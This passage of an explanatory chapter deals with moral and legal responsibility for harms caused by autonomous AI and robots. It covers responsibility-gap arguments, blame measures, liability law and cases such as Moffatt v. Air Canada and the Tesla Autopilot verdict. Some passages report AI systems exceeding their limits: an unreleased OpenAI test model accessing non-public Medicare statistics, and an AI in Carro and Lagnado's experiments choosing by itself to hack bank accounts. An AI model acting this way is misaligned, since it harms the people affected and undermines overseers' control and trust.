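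Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws a stricter conclusion about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom to try for the war crime. His argument is:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they gave warning of the weapon's limits, or if it has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control.
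3. The officer who sent it is not responsible if it really chooses its own targets, because his orders did not determine its choice.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. The comparison also suggests a weakness in both arguments, because a commander who sends children into battle is responsible for sending them, even if he can't predict whom they will shoot. The International Criminal Court's first conviction, in 2012, was of a militia leader for recruiting children and using them in combat.

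The same reply applies to another of Matthias's cases, in which a robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child. The manufacturer could not have predicted the galloping, but it could have foreseen that a robot which experiments with its movements might run into someone. Matthias rejects statistics as an answer because a low error rate does not rule out errors. But people are often responsible for risks they knowingly impose, as surgeons and lorry drivers are. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning.

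This leaves a smaller gap, for harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented. Such harms also happen without learning machines, and Matthias notes that society usually shares their cost. A care robot that follows a fixed rule adds little to this gap, because people chose the rule and can read it. A language model may add more, but most language models do not keep learning while people use them, so the care company can at least test the version it installs.

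### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap. He pointed out that we can hold someone responsible in several ways, such as tracing an act to their character, asking for their reasons or imposing a sanction. If one way does not fit, another may. He thinks these practices are flexible enough for machines that learn.

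In 2022 Peter Königs accepted that there might be responsibility gaps but asked why they would be a problem. If nobody did anything wrong, it is not obvious what is lost when there is nobody to blame. The patient may want compensation and a robot that works, and she can have both even if nobody is to blame. Sparrow would object that relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that fighting without such responsibility treats the enemy like vermin. This objection is strong, but someone who is not guilty can still give the relatives an answer. Königs's view is harder to accept for gaps that a company could have avoided, for example by keeping proper records.

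Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps with different causes, and that Matthias had described only one, the culpability gap. The remedies in the table are suggestions for the care company.

| Gap | What is missing | What the care company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Find out whether anyone ignored a known risk. If nobody did, help the patient without looking for a culprit |
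| Moral accountability | Someone who understands the decision well enough to explain it to the person affected | Give staff explanations they can use and pass on |
| Public accountability | An institution that can explain its use of the system to the public | Give auditors the logs and the reasons for the rules |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job and are able to do it | Assign the job, train people for it and give them time |

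Königs is most convincing about the culpability gap, because blaming an innocent person to close it would be unjust. The company has less excuse for the other three gaps, since it can do much to close them before anyone uses the robot.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything that happens in a war. But they think he overlooked what they call "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to be responsible for whatever autonomous robots do.

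The director of the care company could make such a promise. The patient would then have someone who must answer her and put things right, and the director would have a good reason to demand tests before the robot enters anyone's home. But the promise can't make the director guilty of a fault she could not have known about, just as a parent who pays for a window her child broke takes responsibility for it without having broken it herself. The promise can therefore close a gap in accountability, but not one in culpability. Who makes the promise also matters, because a company that gets a junior employee to sign is mainly protecting itself.

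### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to design systems so that people keep enough control to be responsible. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and Robbins uses it in his case against a principle of explicability. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of it with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
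- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and recognises her own moral responsibility for its effects.

The care robot would fail the tracking condition if it called the nurse as readily over a vitamin pill as over heart medicine. It might fail the tracing condition if the doctor thought the fourteen-hour limit was only a note for colleagues and nobody else understood what the limit did. Neither condition requires a person to approve every call.

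Sparrow doubts that armies will keep requiring human approval for attacks, because people are too slow for some kinds of combat and the enemy can disrupt the radio link. He also notes that a fighter pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer to identify the target. The care company has more time, so a supervisor could review each call before the robot makes it. But if she sees only "Patient at risk. Approve?" a hundred times a day, she has hardly any control and is still likely to be blamed when something goes wrong.

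### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this danger after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error, but the operators had not designed the control room. A clogged pipe that contributed to the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

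In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning came back. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure.

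After the Uber crash in Arizona, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

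Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes that contributed to the accident, but she objects that blaming them hides the people who had as much control or more. She chose her cases to illustrate this pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Investigators had already spent months on the case when it became public, and the technicians had almost no way to notice the malfunction.

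The nurse could easily become the care robot's crumple zone, because the family knows him and he may have been the last person to see the patient. Before blaming him, the company should ask what he knew, how much time he had, and whether he had the authority to overrule the robot.

### Whether the machine could be responsible

If it is unfair to blame the nurse, people may want to blame the robot. Sparrow objects that holding someone responsible makes sense only if they can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. An army that docked a robot's wages, locked it up or destroyed it would be punishing it only if the robot suffered in a way that could make people feel sympathy, and if they would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow believes that machines will never meet this standard. If they did, that would defeat the purpose of building them, because losing a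 robot in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends the opposite view, that future military robots could be morally responsible and blameworthy. On this view, whether people should punish them depends on why it is reasonable to punish humans. If the purpose is to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve, there is no point in punishing a robot without feelings. If the purpose is to improve behaviour, retraining the robot might work, though it is hard to see how that would differ from repairing it.

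*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's position is incoherent because the weapons he describes make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. If that argument is right, a weapon is either a responsible agent or a tool that people are responsible for, with no gap between the two. Sparrow's best answer is the comparison with children, who make real decisions before they are fully responsible for them.

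The care company does not need to settle this dispute, because it would still have to answer for its choice to use the robot. Sparrow assumes that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does, but this seems wrong. If a bar owner hires a doorman he knows is violent, both are responsible when the doorman assaults a customer.

### Measuring how much each contributor mattered

If several people are responsible, we may want to compare them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a formal measure for this. HERA's test, that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, is too simple for this, because if a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, and yet the votes caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. If k is the smallest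 such number, then:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

In the 11–0 election, one voter switching sides would only change the result to 10–1. If five others switch first, the result is 6–5 and her vote decides the election. So k = 5, and each of the eleven voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters could have changed it alone, so k = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

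These numbers measure how critical each cause was, as Chockler explains in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016). They are not shares of a fixed total, since the six voters' degrees add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they do not behave like probabilities either.

The degree of responsibility depends on the actual facts, whether or not the person knew them. The degree of blame depends on what she believed before she acted. It is her expected degree of responsibility over all the situations she considered possible:

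degree of blame = Σ [P(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation]

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each thought there was a one-in-ten chance that his shot would kill the prisoner, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

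### Two faults in the care robot

In the constructed case of the patient in hospital, the robot calls the nurse only if the doctor's time limit is close and the possible harm reaches a level that the care company has set. The robot checks both conditions at the same time. Investigators find two mistakes. The doctor typed forty hours instead of fourteen, and a technician set the level to "severe", so "considerable" harm was no longer enough for a call.

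| Doctor's time limit | Technician's harm level | Does the robot call? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | No (the actual case) |
| Right | Wrong | No |
| Wrong | Right | No |
| Right | Right | Yes |

Correcting only the doctor's mistake would have changed nothing. But if someone had already corrected the technician's setting, the call would have depended on the doctor's entry. One other change is therefore needed (k = 1), so the doctor's mistake has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and by the same reasoning so does the technician's. If it had taken both mistakes to stop the call, correcting either would have been enough, and each would have a degree of 1.

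Suppose the technician expected the patient to miss two doses at some point and was sure that the doctor's entry was right. If she thought there was a one-in-ten chance that her setting would block the call, her degree of blame is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. But if the installation guide said clearly that it would block the call, she should have been certain, and by that standard her degree of blame is 1. This is higher than her degree of responsibility because she did not know that the doctor had made a mistake too. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories consider what people knew, what they should have known, or what they learned afterwards.

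The result also depends on how the investigators model the case. Suppose the second mistake was a wrong telephone number for the nurse, which the robot never dialled because of the doctor's mistake. If the model includes only the two mistakes and whether the robot reached the nurse, the wrong number has a degree of 1/2. If it also includes whether a call failed because of the wrong number, which never happened, the degree is 0. Two investigators could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about how responsible the person who entered the number is.

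### What the number leaves out

The most obvious problem with the measure is that it leaves out rights and duties. The patient's own refusal has a degree of responsibility of 1, because she would not have come to harm if she had taken the second dose. That is higher than the doctor's or the technician's, even though she had a right to refuse and they had a duty to enter the correct values.

It also leaves out people's intentions and the other options they had, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. They say President Truman was certainly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally also requires considering what else he could have done. If the technician had chosen the wrong setting out of spite, her choice would still have a degree of 1/2.

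The size of a contribution does not count either. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and either load would have been enough to make it collapse. Each has a degree of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving causes different weights, which would change the degrees to 0.9 and 0.1. (In their own version the porch can hold 999 pounds. They give each person 1/2, but by their definition it should be 1, since the porch would have held either load alone.)

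Each fault can also look less important when there are more of them. If ten mistakes had each been enough to stop the call, each would have a degree of responsibility of only 1/10, even if the same careless company had made them all. The company should therefore not use these numbers to divide up blame.

Degrees of responsibility are more useful for finding weak points before anything goes wrong. Chockler and Halpern point out that a part with a degree of 1 for a good outcome is critical to it. If the robot can alert the nurse only by telephone, the telephone line has a degree of 1 for the alert. If it also sends a text message over a separate network, each channel has a degree of 1/2, and the nurse still gets the alert if one of them fails.

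### Writing a responsibility statement

The care company should write a responsibility statement before it uses the robot, while people can still change the design or refuse a role. It can do this as follows:

1. List the decisions by which the robot could seriously harm someone, including decisions not to act.
2. For each decision, record who chose the norm and who set the values. Check that these people know what the robot does with them.
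3. Name the people who can intervene. Run a trial to check that they have enough time, information and authority. If they don't, change the design or do not list them as being in control.
4. Name the person who answers to the patient, and a deputy. Both need access to the logs and enough authority to get a rule changed.
5. Record who supplies and maintains each part, which version of the software is in use, and what the robot logs. Investigators will need this to find out who did what and when.
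6. List the known risks that remain, and name the person who decided to accept them.
7. Ask everyone named to sign, and allow them to refuse. Give the patient a readable copy, and revise the statement whenever the software, the rules or the people change.

Part of the statement for the care robot might look like this, with names added:

| Question | Calls to the nurse against the patient's wish |
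|---|---|
| Who chose the norms? | The medical director approved the rule that preventing serious harm comes before privacy. The patient's doctor set the harm level and the time limit, and has confirmed that they can trigger a call. |
| Who can intervene? | The duty supervisor sees the reason for each call and can cancel it or speak to the patient first. The nurse can decide what to do once he arrives, but has no control over calls that the robot fails to make. |
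| Who answers to the patient? | The regional care manager, within two working days. |
| Who accepted the remaining risks? | The medical director accepted that the robot may call unnecessarily because it cannot tell whether a patient has taken a tablet from an old packet. |

Who deserves blame depends on what people later know and do, so the statement does not assign blame in advance. But if the company can't find anyone suitable for one of these roles, it should not install the robot yet.

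## Working out who is legally liable

The responsibility statement names the people who will answer for the robot, but it does not decide who pays if the patient sues. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company, can be liable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that under current American tort law (the law of civil wrongs), an AI system cannot be a defendant, bear fault or compensate a victim. Anyone who wants compensation for harm the robot caused therefore has to trace it to a person or a company.

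### Negligence and product liability

Negligence means causing harm through a lack of reasonable care. In American law, the claimant generally has to prove that:

1. The defendant owed her a duty of care.
2. The defendant was less careful than a reasonable person would have been.
3. The harm would not have happened otherwise (the "but-for" test).
4. The harm was closely enough connected to the carelessness, which usually means that it was foreseeable.
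5. She suffered damage that the law compensates.

The second point is often the hardest to prove about software, because the claimant has to find out what the developer knew and tested.

Product liability concerns the state of the product. Its strict form does not require anyone to have been careless, so a victim can get compensation even when there is a responsibility gap. The classic American argument for strict liability comes from a 1944 case about an exploding bottle, in which Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers. Nguyen and colleagues think this reasoning also fits most AI companies. They report that no American jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products, though ordinary product liability law can still apply to these products.

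A court could also compare the AI system to an employee. An employer generally has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work, even if an employee acted on her own initiative. If the same rule applied to AI, a care company couldn't avoid liability by blaming its robot's "autonomy".

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces its 1985 product liability law. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data.

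A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider, among other things, the needs of the intended users and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning. If a product is meant to prevent damage, they also have to consider any failure to do so, which would matter if a robot failed to call a nurse when it should have.

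The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains that this has been difficult because manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people injured by them do. The directive therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The request has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

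The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose this evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If proof remains excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

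Manufacturers can also defend themselves by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, although member states may remove this defence. They are not normally liable for a defect that arose after the sale, unless it came from a software update under their control or from the lack of a necessary safety update.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December". The old directive still covers earlier products, so the applicable rules depend on when the robot reached the market, not when it hurt someone. A patient harmed in 2028 by a robot sold in 2025 would generally fall under the old rules.

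The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims that an AI system caused damage because of someone's fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A patient who accuses the care company of carelessness therefore has to rely mainly on her own country's law.

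### Dividing a loss of $100,000 in the United States

Suppose an AI system causes a $100,000 loss. A jury finds the victim 10% at fault, the person who used the system 60%, and the company that deployed it 30%. How much the victim gets depends on state law.

Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the damages by the victim's share of the fault, so she can claim $90,000. Under contributory negligence, which a few states such as Maryland and Virginia still use, she gets nothing if she was even slightly at fault.

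If there are several defendants, proportionate liability makes each pay only its own share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any defendant who was partly at fault. That defendant can usually try to recover the others' shares from them, but may fail if they have no money.

| Rules | Victim's total claim | Most she can collect from the deployer |
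|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence and proportionate liability | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative negligence and joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence, with either rule for defendants | $0 | $0 |

If the user is bankrupt, the last column is also what the victim actually gets.

Many states set thresholds for fault. One common rule bars a victim who was at least 50% at fault from recovering anything, so she would get $51,000 at 49% but nothing at 50%. Another rule makes a defendant jointly liable only if it was at least 51% at fault. In the example, only the user meets that threshold, so the victim can't collect the user's share from the deployer if the user has no money.

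The rule that employers are liable for their employees' fault can push a company over the threshold for joint liability. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, so the employer became jointly liable.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims when users can't pay, but a deployer that was 1% at fault might have to pay for nearly everything. The EU directive already exposes manufacturers to that risk. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them. A third party's mistake does not reduce what the companies owe, though the victim's own fault can.

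Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, courts will divide liability in discrimination claims between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, lending and health care, if an automated system materially influenced them. It creates no new joint and several liability. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. Contracts can't make one company cover liability for the other's own discrimination, with an exception for developers whose systems were used in ways they hadn't provided for.

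In the invented swap test, the care robot called the nurse more readily for a woman than for a man. If the patient had a claim under discrimination law, the court would need to know whether the difference came from the developer's model or the care company's instructions.

### A chatbot's false statement

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot, passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay.

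In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the dispute as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made a misleading statement, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that this reliance caused a loss. The airline owed this duty because Moffatt was its customer. It had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

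Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The airline said it would comply.

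The decision does not bind courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, but considers it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. The case also shows that some claims need no technical explanation. A screenshot of the chatbot's answer was enough, and nobody had to find out why the chatbot gave it.

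### A jury divides the fault for a crash

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked car and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that the company had not warned them properly.

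In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and the driver, McGee, responsible for the rest, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had settled separately. The jury valued the losses at about $129 million. Florida generally uses proportionate liability, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. McGee bore most of the blame, but not all of it, unlike the human in Elish's moral crumple zone.

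In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber wants the court to reject any duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed or, failing that, the punitive award limited to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million.

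In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, says the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That argument seems weak by itself, since a company can be reckless even if someone else contributed more to the crash. The group also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, which depends on the evidence about what the company knew and did.

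### A developer answers in public

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing opened non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI said the model had not accessed any personal health records.

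OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared instead and began by apologising. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that OpenAI had delayed telling those affected because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it should have told them much sooner. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him adding that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical staff at the agency. He promised that OpenAI would in future notify those affected even before it fully understood what had happened.

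Kwon did much of what answerability requires. He was senior enough to commit the company, gave reasons for its conduct and did not blame the model. But he agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, so the public depended on the company's own account.

Answering also did not make OpenAI liable. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a review of the breach. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the government plans to make reporting mandatory and create a regulator that can impose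 significant penalties, with a bill due in parliament next year.

The review also proposed a new offence of "failure to prevent". According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a company would commit the offence if its model engaged in harmful activity and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would not need to show that the model intended anything, because the charge would concern the company's precautions.

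### When explanations become evidence

Air Canada lost partly because it did not submit key records. It relied on terms in its contract with passengers but did not give the tribunal a copy, so it failed to prove that defence. It also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. An employee had already admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

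In the Tesla case, a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered crash data from the car's computer that the company had said it could not find. In Australia, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that show delays and worries inside the government too.

The care company should therefore expect a court to read whatever the robot tells the patient. If the robot says "I had no record of last night's tablet", a lawyer will check that against the log. If the robot did have a record, the message could damage the company's credibility more than the original mistake. A false explanation can also itself cause harm. If the robot wrongly tells the patient that she can safely wait until evening, and she falls ill because she relied on this, her claim would resemble Moffatt's.

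If the company explains less because it fears lawsuits, it could weaken its legal position. In the EU, a court that orders disclosure can require evidence in an easily understandable form, and if the defendant withholds it, the court presumes that the product was defective. Colorado will require many deployers to describe a decision with an adverse outcome in plain language within 30 days and to keep records for at least three years, although these duties do not apply to medical devices under federal oversight.

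Apologizing is less legally risky than companies often think. In British Columbia, for example, courts cannot treat an apology as proof of fault, but this protection varies from place to place and does not cover the log.

After a serious incident, the company should preserve the log, the settings and the exact version of the software before anyone corrects them. It should also keep every message the robot sent. Without these records, a later swap test would prove little.

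### Who could be liable for the care robot's error

In the hypothetical case of the hospital patient, the doctor and the technician each made a mistake that was enough on its own to stop the call. Under the strict but-for test, each could argue that her own mistake made no difference, so the patient would lose against both. Many courts avoid this result by treating two faults as causes if either alone would have been enough.

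The manufacturer could also be liable. The robot followed its settings, but the patient could argue that a safe robot would have questioned the doctor's entry of forty hours or warned the technician that her setting blocked the call. Under the EU directive, the care company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the robot or substantially modifies it. Changing a setting that the manufacturer provided for is probably not a substantial modification.

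Any defendant may argue that the patient was at fault for refusing her medicine. She had a right to refuse, and the company installed the robot partly because patients sometimes do. But if a jury in a contributory negligence state assigned her even 1% of the fault, she could lose her whole negligence claim.

The table gives the main claims in outline, and a lawyer would have to check them against local law.

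| Who claims | Against whom | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The patient, for her injury | The robot's manufacturer | Under the new EU directive, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The presumptions may help her. |
| The patient, for her injury | The care company | That the company or its technician did not take reasonable care, and that this caused her injury. |
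| The patient, for her injury | The doctor or the doctor's employer | That a careful doctor would not have made or missed the typing error, and that it caused her injury. |
| The patient, for her injury | The nurse | That he had a duty to check on her and had reason to know about the missed doses. Without a call from the robot, this claim would probably fail. |
| The patient, for the loss of privacy when the robot called at 8.10 | The care company | In the EU, that the company broke data protection law and that this caused her damage. The product liability directive does not cover a loss of privacy as such. |
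| The manufacturer, after compensating her | The supplier of a software component | That the component was defective and caused the damage. The manufacturer cannot claim if the supplier was a small company and their contract waived this right. |

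## Predicting whom people will blame

A patient's family may blame someone they have no legal claim against, such as the nurse. The care company needs to anticipate this, because a responsibility statement achieves little if its readers blame someone else. The company can use psychological research to make rough predictions.

### The path model of blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) distinguishes blame from anger and from judging an act wrong. People can be angry at the weather, and they can call an act wrong without saying much about why. Blame is always directed at a person or group, and social norms require the blamer to give grounds for it.

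Their path model describes the questions that people settle on the way to blame, often quickly and without noticing:

1. Did something happen that violated a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it? If not, people may be sad or angry, but they have nobody to blame.
3. Did the person do it intentionally?
4. If so, what were her reasons? Good reasons leave little blame, and bad ones leave the most.
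5. If not, should she have prevented it (obligation), and could she have done so (capacity)?

The care robot called the nurse at 8.10 on purpose, so people who treat it as an agent will ask for its reasons. This fits the finding that justifications reduce disapproval of robots more than bare explanations do. A month later the robot failed to call and the patient ended up in hospital. Nobody intended this, so people will ask who should have prevented the harm and who could have. The doctor who typed forty hours instead of fourteen had a duty to enter the right number and could have done so. The nurse received no alert, so he probably could not have done anything.

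Nguyen and colleagues tested the model's predictions about unintended harm. People acting as jurors said whether each party in a case had an obligation and a capacity to prevent the harm, and divided the fault. In 84% of the pairs where one party met more of these conditions than the other, that party received at least as much fault. Shuffling the shares at random would have produced this result in 58% of the pairs. The model was much worse at predicting how much fault each party would receive. When two parties met the same conditions, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance. Participants answered questions about the conditions just before they first divided the fault, which may have made their answers more consistent than in ordinary life.

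Other research suggests that causation may matter more than the model implies. Mandel (2009), in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, found that of people's ratings of causal impact, control and foreseeability, only those of causal impact predicted how much they blamed each actor. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, replies to Malle and colleagues that the process may run in both directions, so someone who already blames the nurse may come to see him as having played a larger part in the events. The path model is therefore better at predicting the order in which people will blame the parties than how much they will blame each one.

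### When the AI chooses illegal means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a man asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants rated how much blame the man and the AI each deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

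Fifty people read this story in the first experiment. They blamed the AI more than the man, and thought it had contributed more to the losses and was better able to foresee them. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. A third experiment, with 160 people, swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the man did the hacking.

| Who decided what | Blame for the man | Blame for the AI |
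|---|---|---|
| The man asks for money, and the AI decides to hack (first experiment) | 45 | 78 |
| The man tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| The man asks for money, and the AI decides to hack (repeated) | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the man to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money, and the man decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

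The order reversed when the man chose the means as well as the goal. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to autonomy, arguing that people blame an AI less if it seems to be only following instructions. But the man who ordered the hacking was also a criminal, while the man who asked for money was not, so part of the difference must come from his bad intention. The AI also got about the same blame score whether or not it had chosen the goal itself, so more autonomy did not always bring more blame.

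Swapping the roles between experiments showed that people judge a human more harshly than an AI for the same act. A man who decided to hack the bank scored 94, while an AI that made the same decision scored 74. A man who ordered the hack scored 87, and an AI that ordered it scored 57. These comparisons are less reliable than those within each experiment, because the experiments used different participants at different times and the later group was seven years older on average.

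In a fourth experiment, the story also included the AI's developer. In one version, the developer knew from tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. When the man ordered the hacking, he scored 88 for blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49. Participants thought the developer had been better able than the man to foresee the harm. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had skipped proper safety tests and the man had gone shopping while the AI worked. Blame for the man fell from about 50 to below 40, even though he had now been careless, while blame for the AI hardly changed.

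Carro and Lagnado say that these results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts autonomously. But philosophers such as Matthias dispute that those humans deserve the blame, and findings about whom people blame cannot settle that question.

### When jurors can no longer blame the AI

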